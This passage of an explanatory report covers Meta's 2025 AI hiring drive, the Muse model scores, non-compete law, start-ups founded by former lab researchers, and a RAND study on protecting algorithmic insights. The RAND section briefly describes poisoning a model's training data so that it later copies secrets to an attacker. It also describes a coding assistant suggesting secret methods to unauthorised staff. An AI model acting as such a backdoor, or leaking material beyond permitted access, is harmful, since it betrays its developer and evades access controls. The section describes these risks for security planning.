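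### Whom Meta hired and what it paid

On 30 June 2025 Zuckerberg put Meta's AI projects under a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and made Alexandr Wang the company's first chief AI officer (Fortune, 2025). Wang had run Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. Meta had just paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale, and Wang joined Meta as part of the deal, according to eWeek's *Meta’s New Superintelligence Division*. Nat Friedman, a former head of the software company GitHub, was to lead the lab with him.

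Zuckerberg's memo to staff, which Fortune (2025) published, introduced most of the recruits by what they had built at their previous employers. Trapit Bansal had pioneered RL on chains of thought at OpenAI and helped create the series of models that began with o1. Ji Lin had worked on o3, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. Joel Pobar, who had earlier spent 11 years at Meta, came from Anthropic, where he worked on running trained models efficiently.

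Meta had soon hired at least 16 people from other companies, ten of them from OpenAI, according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*. They included Shengjia Zhao, one of the creators of ChatGPT, and Jack Rae, a technical lead for pretraining at Google and the first author of the Gopher paper. Together, the recruits had worked on every stage of building a leading model.

Reports of what Meta paid vary, and some were exaggerated. Fortune (2025) described offers of up to $300 million over four years, a figure Meta disputed. Sam Altman of OpenAI said Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Bort and Temkin (2025), in *Meta is offering multi-million pay for AI researchers*, cited a researcher who had joined Meta and a leaked staff meeting as evidence that nobody was getting such a bonus.

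Some pay packages were still very large. Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old who had worked at the Allen Institute, reportedly agreed to $250 million over four years, according to Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025). That averages $62.5 million a year, about what Apple paid its chief executive, Tim Cook, in 2024, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Ruoming Pang, who had led Apple's work on AI models, reportedly got $200 million over several years. Much of the money was in Meta stock, which recruits could lose if they left early.

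Some of the hires left early anyway. Avi Verma and Ethan Knight returned to OpenAI in August 2025 after less than a month, and Rishabh Agarwal, another researcher, announced his departure at about the same time. Pang left for OpenAI in early 2026, after about seven months. Meta also cut roughly 600 jobs from its AI organisation in October 2025, mostly outside the new core team. AI workers told The Verge, in an article copied by techyes, that some people had turned Meta down because money was not enough to attract them.

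### The models that followed

Meta released Muse Spark, the laboratory's first model, on 8 April 2026. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, gave it 52 points on an index that combines about ten tests (*Muse Spark*, 2026). Only three models scored higher, and the best two scored 57, according to *Life After Llama*. Llama 4 Maverick had scored 18 and the smaller Llama 4 Scout 13.

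Fortune (2026) noted that the new model beat its rivals on HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult health questions, but trailed slightly on graduate-level science. It was weaker at work that takes many steps, such as programming or preparing business documents, and Meta acknowledged the gap. Meta then released three updates by September and a larger model, Muse Wonder, in October. *Muse Spark 1.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) and *Muse Spark 1.3* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) give scores for two of the updates, and *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (Chen, 2026) gives Muse Wonder's scores at its release.

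| Month in 2026 | Meta's model | Score | Best model from a rival | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Muse Spark | 52 | Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 | 57 |
| July | Muse Spark 1.1 | 51 | Claude Fable 5 | 60 |
| September | Muse Spark 1.3 (limited preview) | 62 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 |
| October | Muse Wonder Full | 56 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 |

The index changed several times during the year, so only scores in the same row are comparable. Judging by the table, Meta stayed within ten points of the leader from April and was almost level by October.

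The standard version of Muse Wonder did much worse against OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a harder version of the index, introduced on 27 October. Artificial Analysis (2026) based 60 per cent of the new index on tests whose questions or answers are private, which makes it harder for a developer to prepare a model for them. Muse Wonder had scored 52 on the old index, one point behind GPT-6 Astra. On the new one, GPT-6 Astra scored 57, and Muse Wonder scored 44 according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026).

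Muse Wonder Full, the more capable version, had the highest score on one of the new index's nine tests, which covers reasoning about professional documents. The announcement does not give the model's overall score, but Anthropic and OpenAI made the top five models, and the next best, from Google, scored 50. Muse Wonder Full was therefore probably at least eight points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58.

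Meta may have lost ground partly because it had tuned its models to the public tests, but the new index also puts half its weight on coding and science, and other developers lost ground too. The best model from Moonshot AI went from 3 points behind the leader to 12.

Other labs have since released stronger models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra at 62, five points above GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 higher still. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has 60. Muse Wonder is also expensive for its level, at $6.95 per task in the index, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 at $1.27 per task. In late 2026, Meta can build a model that would have led the field not long ago, but it is behind at least three other American companies.

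### What the recruits added to Meta's compute

Llama 4 is good evidence that compute was not enough, because Meta had plenty of it in early 2025 and still fell behind. Something else must have changed by April 2026, and the new staff are an obvious candidate. But the rise from 18 to 52 overstates their contribution, because the Llama 4 models answered without reasoning first, while Muse Spark writes a chain of thought. DeepSeek had published a way to train such a model before Llama 4 came out, so Meta could learn the basic method without Bansal, but it still needed people who could make it work on a large scale.

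A better measure is Meta's own claim, in *Introducing Muse Spark*, that its new methods reached Llama 4 Maverick's level with less than a tenth of the training compute. Some of that saving would have come without the recruits, because a year of progress at the 2012–2023 rate would have cut the compute needed by a factor of about 2.8. This leaves a factor of about 3.6 (10 ÷ 2.8) to be explained by changes specific to Meta. The recruits may account for much of it, but so may mistakes in Llama 4 that a reorganised team would have corrected without them. General progress may also have been faster than it was between 2012 and 2023, in which case less of the saving was specific to Meta.

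Z.ai is a useful comparison because it had far less compute than Meta and no comparable hiring drive. In July its GLM-5.2 tied with Muse Spark 1.1, and in September its GLM-5.3 was one point behind the version of Muse Spark 1.3 that Meta was selling. By those scores, Meta's spending had gained it very little, but the October index shows a clearer gap between the two companies. GLM-5.3 scored 32 and Muse Spark 1.3 scored 37, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3*. Muse Wonder scored 44.

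Compute probably explains much of the improvement from Muse Spark to Muse Wonder. *Muse Wonder* (2026) says that Meta trained the model at Prometheus, a data centre that draws about a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Meta compared Muse Wonder Full with Muse Spark 1.3 on tasks that post-training had targeted and tasks that it had not. Given its score on the targeted tasks, Muse Wonder Full did better on the others than Muse Spark's results would predict. Meta attributes this to larger, stronger base models, which take more compute to pretrain.

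The recruits were also the cheaper part of the effort. If all 16 had received $300 million, which none of them was offered, they would have cost $4.8 billion over four years. Zuckerberg pledged hundreds of billions of dollars for data centres within days of launching the laboratory, according to Reuters' *Zuckerberg's Meta Superintelligence Labs poaches top AI talent in Silicon Valley* (2025). These figures don't show how much the recruits or the data centres each contributed, because Meta changed its staff, organisation, data and hardware in the same year. The recruits plausibly spared Meta many months of trial and error, but a company without the data centres could not have achieved the same result by hiring the same people.

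### What a researcher may take to a new employer

American law lets people who change jobs use their general skill and experience. A researcher who helped build o1 may advise Meta to spend more on RL, choose between two proposed experiments, or look at a failing training run and guess the cause. She may not hand over trade secrets, which could include OpenAI's code, the problems it trains models on and its exact data mixture. The law generally treats memorised secrets the same as copied files, but memorisation is much harder to detect.

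Knowledge of what failed falls somewhere between general expertise and trade secrets. People who work on large models learn to distrust certain ideas, and no court can make them forget that. But a specific negative result can be a trade secret, such as a costly series of experiments showing that a method does not work at scale. An employer would struggle to enforce this, because the only trace of the leak might be an experiment that its competitor never ran.

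Companies elsewhere often use non-compete agreements, which bar an employee from joining a rival for a time after leaving. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters, has refused to enforce them since 1872, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a business. Since 2024, state law has also declared them void when an employee signed them outside California. Courts in some other states will bar a person from a similar job on the ground that they would inevitably use their old employer's secrets, but California courts reject that argument. So OpenAI could not lawfully stop its researchers from going to Meta and could only try to persuade them to stay.

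Employers have more power in Britain, where courts enforce non-competes that are no broader than reasonably necessary to protect the business. Contracts can also require months of notice, and employers can put departing staff on garden leave, meaning they spend that time at home on full pay. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that London-based Google DeepMind had barred some of its British staff from joining competitors for up to a year. At the rate of progress used above, the rest of the field would need only about a third of the compute to reach the same performance after a year. Any particular trick the researcher knew would lose more of its value in that time than the researcher's judgement.

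In California, companies have to rely on trade-secret law. In August 2025 Elon Musk's xAI sued Xuechen Li, an early engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok models before he resigned. A federal judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at a competitor, which shows that even in California a credible accusation of copying can delay a move to a rival.

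xAI had less success against the company that had hired him. In September it sued OpenAI, alleging a campaign to obtain its secrets by recruiting several of its employees. The judge dismissed the first version of that complaint in February 2026, with permission to amend it, because xAI had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI had encouraged anyone to steal secrets or that the recruits had used them there. Hiring several people from one competitor is lawful, and a plaintiff needs evidence of something more.

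### Who moves where

The available figures suggest that staff move mainly towards the leading AI companies, which makes hiring less likely to close the gap. SignalFire, a venture-capital firm that tracks careers from public profiles, found in its 2025 report on technology workers that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse. Between Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour. Anthropic had kept 80 per cent of its staff after two years and Meta 64 per cent, the lowest share of the four companies. The figures predate Meta's hiring drive, and the ratios partly reflect Anthropic's rapid growth.

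Meta's rivals also hired key people from Meta and from one another, which pushed up pay across the industry, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. Some researchers leave to found companies, which then recruit from the older labs.

AI researchers still tend to favour the United States over China. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, found that of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Pay is one reason. Epoch AI estimates that a junior researcher earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Even after adjusting for lower prices in China, the American companies pay about twice as much.

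Important exceptions include Wu Yonghui, who left Google in 2025 to lead AI research at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI for Tencent and became its chief AI scientist. One senior researcher can bring a lot of know-how, but DeepSeek did not depend on hires like these. In 2025 the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, examined the careers of about 200 researchers credited on DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China.

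Epoch AI doubts that developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute can make up the difference through the exchange of people and ideas. Researchers do move from richer companies to smaller ones, for instance from OpenAI to the French company Mistral, but they also move the other way, and the richer companies can pay more. The leaders can also read whatever the smaller developers publish. Meta was behind in 2025 too, but it could outbid almost anyone and had the chips to put its recruits to work.

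## Four companies founded by people who left older AI labs

Researchers who leave a leading developer can also raise money and start a company. Anthropic began this way in 2021 and now competes with OpenAI for first place. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, has also built models that match the best. Former leaders of OpenAI founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in 2024 and Thinking Machines Lab in 2025, and neither has released a frontier model.

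| | Anthropic | xAI | SSI | Thinking Machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | Early 2021 | March 2023 | June 2024 | February 2025 |
| Founders' main earlier employers | OpenAI | Google, DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft | OpenAI, Apple | OpenAI |
| Money raised | About $8 billion by the time it drew level, including pledges | About $12 billion by the time it drew level | About $8 billion | Over $2 billion |
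| First model | December 2021 (research), March 2023 (public) | November 2023 | None released | July 2026 |
| Level with the best | March 2024 | February 2025 | Not known to be | No |
| Best score on the October 2026 index | 58 (first place) | 50 at most | None | About 25 |

The last row uses the harder index that Artificial Analysis introduced in October.

### What Anthropic's founders knew

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left at the end of 2020. He founded Anthropic with his sister Daniela and five other former OpenAI employees. According to Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025), the split came from disagreements over safety, including how quickly to release frontier models.

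The group knew as much as anyone about building large language models. Tom Brown was the first author of the GPT-3 paper, and Benjamin Mann, its second author, also moved to Anthropic. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish had led the research on scaling laws that persuaded OpenAI to build a model that large. In January 2020 they published a formula for the smooth fall in prediction error that GPT-3 later extended:

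error ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Ten times as much compute multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of 11 per cent. Because the curve is regular, a team can train several small, cheap models and forecast how a much larger one will perform. A company that can afford only one or two big training runs needs these forecasts more than a rich one does.

Nearly all of this was public by the time the founders left. Anyone could read both papers, and DeepMind had already finished Gopher. But the founders had trained GPT-3 themselves, so they knew the practical problems that the papers left out. They were also convinced that bigger models would keep getting better, which many investors and researchers still doubted. Their reputations made it easier to raise money and hire.

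They also took at least one mistake with them. The scaling-law paper advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on making models larger, and DeepMind corrected this advice in 2022.

### Three years to catch up with OpenAI

Anthropic raised $124 million in May 2021, about two and a half times Cottier's estimate of the cost of computing for the whole GPT-3 project. In December it described a model with 52 billion weights, trained on 400 billion tokens. Training it took about 6 × 52 billion × 400 billion, or 1.2 × 10²³, operations. This is 40 per cent of GPT-3's total, but enough to pass Cottier's threshold for a GPT-3-like model. Anthropic reached that threshold within a year of its founding and 19 months after OpenAI's GPT-3 paper. Meta, a far richer company, took 23 months to publish its copy of GPT-3.

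Anthropic raised another $580 million in April 2022, most of it from people connected with the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed that November. Anthropic had a first version of Claude by the summer of 2022 but held it back, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in the meantime. Claude went on sale in March 2023, on the day OpenAI released GPT-4, which was clearly better.

Anthropic then sought much more money, telling investors in 2023 that it needed about $1 billion for its next model and that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 might be too far ahead for anyone else to catch. That year, Amazon promised up to $4 billion and Google up to $2 billion. Both also rented chips to Anthropic.

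Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, was the first Claude model to match OpenAI's best. It solved 50.4 per cent of the science problems in GPQA Diamond, compared with 35.7 per cent for GPT-4. Anthropic used the original GPT-4 for this comparison, which somewhat overstated Opus's lead because OpenAI had since released better versions. But later that month, Opus narrowly overtook the newest version on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them.

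Anthropic took a little over three years to match the best models on sale. But OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, and may have had a better unreleased model by the time Claude 3 came out.

Anthropic has mostly stayed near the front since then and has held first place for much of 2026, largely using rented chips. In October 2025 it announced a deal for up to a million of Google's AI chips, so Google now supplies compute to a company whose models outscore Google's.

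Other founders would find this hard to repeat. OpenAI and Anthropic together raised only $5.3 billion between OpenAI's founding in 2015 and the release of ChatGPT, according to Radical Ventures, an investment firm with stakes in many younger AI companies. In late 2025 Axios put the cost of training one frontier-sized model at hundreds of millions of dollars, which is more than Anthropic's entire first round, and said it could soon approach $1 billion.

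### How quickly xAI closed the gap

Musk registered xAI in March 2023 and announced it in July with 11 co-founders, most of whom came from Google, DeepMind, OpenAI or Microsoft. Igor Babuschkin, for example, had worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI. The company presented its first model, Grok-1, in November, eight months after it was registered. By xAI's own figures, Grok-1 beat the model behind the original ChatGPT but was well behind GPT-4.

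xAI then spent on a scale that Anthropic could not have matched at the same age. It raised $6 billion in May 2024 and another $6 billion in December. In a disused factory in Memphis it installed 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, by its own account in 122 days, and it doubled the number in 92 more. At about $30,000 each, the first 100,000 chips would have cost some $3 billion.

Grok 3, which xAI trained there, took first place on Chatbot Arena in February 2025, 23 months after the company's founding. Epoch AI estimated that training it took about 4 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly ten times its speculative estimate for o1 and a hundred times its estimate for R1, which DeepSeek had released a month earlier. Several companies had comparable know-how by then, but very few had this much compute.

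Compute only partly explains xAI's speed. A company starting in 2023 could read much that Anthropic's founders had to work out for themselves, including DeepMind's corrected advice on model size and the details of Meta's Llama models. Musk later admitted that xAI also had some help from OpenAI's outputs. The experienced staff were probably necessary too, as Meta's trouble with Llama 4 suggests.

xAI has found it harder to stay level. Its models had dropped well behind by the spring of 2026, a few months after Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought it. The combined AI business now uses the name SpaceXAI. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) gave Grok 4.6 a score of 61 in August, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and two points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5. It had gained 23 points over Grok 4.3 and charged at least 60 per cent less per token than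 either rival. Yet on the October index SpaceXAI was at least eight points behind the leader again, since only Anthropic and OpenAI had models above 50.

Six of xAI's 12 founders had left by February 2026, before Grok 4.6 came out, so the company evidently did not need all of them to stay. By then, much of what they knew was probably in its code and in the heads of people they had trained.

### Safe Superintelligence

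Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist. He left in 2024 and started SSI with Daniel Levy, also from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, who had worked on AI at Apple, according to ITPro's *OpenAI's former chief scientist just raised $1bn for a new firm*. They said they would build a single product, a safe superintelligence, and promised investors "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles", as Fortune (2024) reported.

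*When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch, reconstructs the history of Safe Superintelligence (SSI). SSI raised $1 billion in September 2024, $2 billion in April 2025 and $5 billion from Nvidia in July 2026. It has about 50 employees, so it has raised about $160 million per employee. Meta reportedly tried to buy SSI in 2025, and after Sutskever refused, Gross left to join Meta's new laboratory.

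As of 14 November 2026, SSI had released no model, paper or public demonstration in 29 months, according to FutureSearch (2026). A launch in August, rumoured by an investor, did not happen. FutureSearch now gives an 8 per cent chance that SSI will release or announce anything before the end of the year, down from 38 per cent in August. It thinks the most likely outcome is still no release or announcement by the end of 2028.

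It is hard to tell from this what Sutskever's know-how has achieved. SSI has used Google's chips since 2025, and its deal with Nvidia should increase its compute tenfold within 12 months (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). Sutskever justified the deal by saying SSI had "research that is worthy of scaling up". Nvidia may have seen some of that research before investing, but it also sells the chips SSI will buy, so its investment is weak evidence that the research is good. SSI could also reach the frontier without telling anyone, which would make it hard for outsiders to count frontier developers.

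### Thinking Machines and the training of Inkling

Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines with about two dozen researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind. They included John Schulman, an OpenAI founder who had spent a few months at Anthropic, and Lilian Weng, who had led safety research at OpenAI. Investors put $2 billion into the company in July 2025, valuing it at about $12 billion. In January 2026 three co-founders went back to OpenAI, and talks to raise money at a $50 billion valuation reportedly collapsed, according to FutureSearch.

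The company's first product, Tinker, lets customers fine-tune open-weight models. The company released its own model, Inkling, in July 2026, 17 months after its founding. Inkling has 975 billion weights and uses 41 billion of them for each token. Pretraining on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video took roughly 6 × 41 billion × 45 trillion operations, or 1.1 × 10²⁵. That is more than three times the number used for DeepSeek's V3-Base, but about 1/36 of the estimate for Grok 3.

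Inkling ranked thirteenth on Artificial Analysis' index when it came out, with 41 points to Claude Fable 5's 60. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* acknowledges that it is not the strongest model available, open or closed, and presents it as a good base for customers to adapt. The announcement includes these scores, some of which come from the companies concerned:

| Test | Inkling | Kimi K2.5 | Claude Fable 5 |
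|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, text only (expert questions) | 29.7% | 29.4% | 53.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 87.2% | 87.9% | 92.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 77.6% | 76.8% | 95.0% |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder software tasks) | 54.3% | 50.7% | 80.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (work on a command line) | 63.8% | 51.3% | 84.6% |

Moonshot had released Kimi K2.5 about six months earlier, and Thinking Machines used its outputs to train Inkling. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* says that the company pretrained Inkling independently but started its supervised fine-tuning with synthetic data from Kimi K2.5. Thinking Machines' own account confirms this and says the data was "generated by open-weights models including Kimi K2.5", so Kimi was not the only source. This step used a small fraction of the compute, and most of the rest went to reinforcement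 learning.

Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) places the Kimi data in Inkling's "final training phase". That is accurate if it means all of post-training, but the fine-tuning came at the start of post-training. Inkling then made more than 30 million attempts at problems during RL, about six times as many as DeepSeek's R1-Zero. The documents published with the model are less informative than the announcement. The Thinking Machines Lab model card mentions synthetic data without naming any teacher, and in *Inkling* (2026), Willison found almost nothing of interest in the separate training data document.

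A training step that uses a small share of the compute can still provide a large share of the benefit, as DeepSeek's distilled models showed. Thinking Machines has not published Inkling's scores from before and after the fine-tuning, so outsiders cannot work out how much Kimi contributed. RL evidently mattered, since the company's chart shows reasoning scores rising steadily throughout the RL training.

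Sequoia, which wants American developers to sell training rights, focuses more on the legal position. Moonshot gives away Kimi's weights, so Thinking Machines could generate as much data from Kimi as it liked, which it could not have done with GPT or Claude. If Anthropic is right that Moonshot trained on Claude's outputs, some of Claude's ability may have reached Inkling indirectly.

Inkling also drew on published research. Its division into many small expert networks, only a few of which process each token, largely follows DeepSeek-V3. The founders' experience probably helped them combine all this into a working model on the first attempt, but the model did not reach the frontier. They do seem to be learning quickly. Inkling-Small, previewed at the same time, uses only 12 billion weights per token. Better pretraining data and methods let it match or beat Inkling on many tests, though it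 is much weaker at recalling facts.

Thinking Machines will soon have far more compute. NVIDIA has agreed to deploy at least a gigawatt of its next-generation systems for the company, starting in early 2027, and Google Cloud will provide more under a deal worth billions of dollars. If Inkling's successors are still far behind after that, a lack of compute will be a less convincing explanation.

### How often such companies fail

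Anthropic and xAI are famous because they succeeded, so judging a new company's chances by them alone is too optimistic. A better comparison would include the companies that started with similar people and plans. Cohere, Anthropic, Character.AI, Adept, Inflection, Mistral and xAI are seven of the best-funded companies that former employees of Google, DeepMind, OpenAI or Meta founded between 2019 and 2023 to build general language models.

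Two of the seven companies caught up with the leading AI labs. Cohere and Mistral still sell their own models, mainly to businesses, but neither has led the field. The other three lost their leaders to larger companies in 2024. Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff, Google rehired the founders of Character.AI, and Amazon hired the founders of Adept. According to aggregoctt's *The OpenAI mafia*, Adept co-founder David Luan, previously OpenAI's vice-president of engineering, went on to run Amazon's lab for AI agents. Inflection turned to business software, and Character.AI stopped training large models from scratch.

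Inflection had come close to the frontier. It had raised about $1.5 billion, and in March 2024 it announced a model that, by its own figures, reached more than 94 per cent of GPT-4's average performance with 40 per cent of the training compute. But it had not found a way to pay for its next few models, and Microsoft hired Inflection's leaders less than two weeks after the announcement.

Two out of seven probably overstates the success rate, because the list leaves out companies that never raised much money. Most companies founded since then are too young to judge. Radical Ventures counts more than 40 "NeoLabs", start-ups that researchers founded to pursue long-term technical breakthroughs, and says they raised $40 billion over three years. Founders from DeepMind outnumber those from the other three frontier labs combined. The firm does not say how many NeoLabs have already closed or been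 sold, but it expects most will not reach the frontier. It describes a sale to a larger company that mainly wants the staff as the middle outcome between success and collapse, even though the firm has an interest in making such investments look attractive.

In *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*, FutureSearch forecasts when six of these companies will first have a frontier model, giving ranges from the 10th to the 90th percentile.

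| Company | Money raised | Median forecast | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSI | About $8 billion | April 2031 | 2027 to 2039 |
| Reflection AI | About $4.6 billion | October 2031 | 2028 to never |
| Thinking Machines | Over $2 billion | January 2032 | 2028 to 2041 |
| Ineffable Intelligence | $1.1 billion | October 2036 | 2029 to never |
| Discovery Loop | First round not closed | January 2038 | 2029 to never |
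| AMI Labs | About $1 billion | June 2039 | 2030 to never |

These dates are little more than informed guesses, as the wide ranges suggest. The test is also strict, since a company that releases models must have one of the five best on a recognised index. Google would have failed it in late October 2026. The last three companies are also pursuing other kinds of AI or automated research, so a ranking of language models may measure their progress poorly.

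Reflection AI most closely follows the older pattern of researchers leaving a big lab to build a large language model. Former DeepMind researchers founded it in March 2024, and it now has about 230 employees. It rents its compute from SpaceX for $150 million a month, on a lease that either side can end with 90 days' notice. Its first open-weight model, Beam 1.0, came out in October 2026, 31 months after the company's founding, and scored 30 on Artificial Analysis' index, when fifth place required 54.

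## RAND's study of what it would take to keep algorithmic insights secret

The founders of Anthropic and Thinking Machines took what they knew with them when they left OpenAI. A rival can also learn a developer's unpublished methods without hiring anyone, for instance by breaking into its message system, bribing an employee or getting a researcher to talk at a conference. In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published RAND's study of how a developer could prevent this. They concluded that a company could probably stop criminals without becoming unrecognisable, but that stopping the most capable states would require changing how researchers work and travel, and perhaps where they live.

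### A leak that involved no weights

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a *New York Times* article reprinted by The Star, reports that the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Securing the weights alone would therefore not have prevented the theft.

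OpenAI told its staff about the intrusion in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI. Its executives thought the hacker had acted alone and knew of no link to any foreign state, and the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners. Outsiders learned of the intrusion from the newspaper more than a year later. The case is good evidence that insights can leak this way, but outsiders still don't know which methods the hacker read about or whether a rival used them, so they can't judge how valuable the leak was.

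Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a technical programme manager at OpenAI, wrote to the board after the intrusion, arguing that the company was doing too little to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024. He said he was dismissed for leaking other information, and the company said his security concerns had not led to his departure.

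### Forty-four ways to lose an insight

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 with twenty experts, ten taking part in person and ten in writing. They also interviewed eight experts at greater length. The experts judged which attack methods were feasible for attackers of five strengths, and which defences would help. The researchers then compared the two sets of answers to find where a proposed level of security was too weak or too strict.

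They ended up with 44 methods of attack. RAND's 2024 study of weights had already listed 38 of these, and the other six are new:

- watching or listening from outside a building
- planting cameras or microphones inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- drawing information out of an employee in apparently innocent conversation
- learning from former employees
- tampering with a model's training data so that the model later copies secrets to a place the attacker can reach

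Most of these would be useless for stealing terabytes of weights, but a photograph of a whiteboard can capture a whole insight. They also require little skill. In a 2016 experiment at 46 companies, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, hired testers obtained sensitive information by looking around in 91 per cent of attempts. About half of the attempts took less than 15 minutes.

The experts worried most about people, especially employees who give something away in casual conversation without realising it is sensitive. They also thought that even an amateur with a few days and $1,000 could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems or former employees. AI coding assistants are another risk, because one that can read all of a company's code may suggest part of a secret method to an employee who isn't allowed to see it.

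Of the 20 experts, only one is listed as a specialist in AI research and one in AI safety. Most of the others worked in security or intelligence, so they were better placed to judge an attack than how much a defence would slow research. The proposed levels rest on the experts' judgement and past cases, since nobody has tested the complete sets of defences at an AI company.

### What makes an insight hard to protect

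Four properties affect how hard an insight is to protect: its size, how many people need access to it, the medium it is in, and whether outsiders can observe it. Two more, transferability and shelf life, affect how much the insight is worth to a thief. DeepMind's March 2022 finding that developers were making models too large and training them on too little text can illustrate all six. DeepMind published it, but suppose the company had tried to keep it secret.

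The finding is a rule of thumb that a model should train on about 20 tokens per weight, whereas GPT-3 had used fewer than two. Anyone who heard this once could remember it. DeepMind would also have struggled to restrict access to it, because the people who plan a training run, prepare its data and reserve its chips all need to know roughly how big the model is and how much text it will train on.

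The rule would have existed in several places, including research notes, the settings files of training runs, slides for managers and the researchers' memories. Each needs its own defence, and encryption cannot protect what researchers remember. A thief who stole the weights could also have learned half of the rule by counting them, but not the other half, the number of tokens.

Customers might also have noticed a difference. A model built by the rule is smaller than an equally capable one built the old way, so it answers faster and costs less to run. A rival could have guessed from this that the model was small, but not whether its developer had used more text, better text or a new architecture. Other insights are much easier or harder to observe. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the reasoning model as an idea that outsiders easily notice and reproduce, while some training tricks leave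 no visible trace in the finished model.

The finding applies to almost any large language model, whoever trains it. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that it cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of two to four at the scale of the leading models.

An insight's shelf life depends on how long it stays useful and how long someone else takes to find it. DeepMind's finding stayed useful for years. Even if DeepMind had kept it secret, it probably would not have stayed exclusive for as long, because any lab that could afford to train a few hundred small models could have repeated the experiments. But the mistaken advice it replaced had been accepted for more than two years, so rivals might not have thought to look.

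Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. The attention mechanism at the core of the transformer could have leaked through an overheard phone call. A company therefore cannot rely on guarding a few large files to protect its insights, as it can with weights.

### What each security level asks of a company

The study defines five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, for the same five classes of attacker as RAND's security levels (SLs) for weights. Each ISL builds on the measures in the matching SL, though a company may choose different levels for the two, such as SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its insights.

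The main defence is compartmentalisation: dividing secrets into groups and letting each person see only the groups they need. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate it with a fictional researcher, Dr Chen, who helps choose training data. Another team at her company has a secret training recipe that saves a lot of compute, and she needs to know how well it works with different kinds of data.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main additions | How Dr Chen gets her answer |
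|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | Software that watches laptops and networks for attacks | She opens the other team's files and reads the whole recipe |
| ISL2 | Most professionals looking for an easy target | Encrypted devices, security training, sharing only with those who need to know | Her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary |
| ISL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Formal compartments with code names, no personal devices, monitoring for unusual behaviour | A member of the other team writes a summary that leaves out the techniques, and the system logs the transfer and raises an alert |
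| ISL4 | Most operations by leading state groups | Separate encryption keys for each compartment, networks cut off from the internet, shielded rooms | Two people approve the transfer, and her copy carries a hidden mark that would help trace a leak |
| ISL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Isolated buildings, government-style clearance, no remote work | She doesn't know who works on the recipe, so an administrator passes on her request and the reply comes by hand on a storage device |

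Without compartments, a colleague would paste the recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. OpenAI's employees were doing something close to this on their forum in 2023. ISL2 might not have kept the hacker out, but it would have left less on the forum to steal.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think many AI companies probably already have the measures in ISL1 and ISL2. ISL3 is noticeably less convenient, but security-conscious defence contractors already work in a similar way.

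The change at ISL4 is much larger. Researchers leave their phones outside secure areas, and the company screens them when they leave. They discuss the most sensitive ideas only in soundproofed rooms. They need approval to travel abroad, and they report relationships that might expose them to pressure. The company reviews papers and blog posts that touch on sensitive work. Researchers can work remotely only from a few approved offices and cannot use another company's cloud-based coding assistant.

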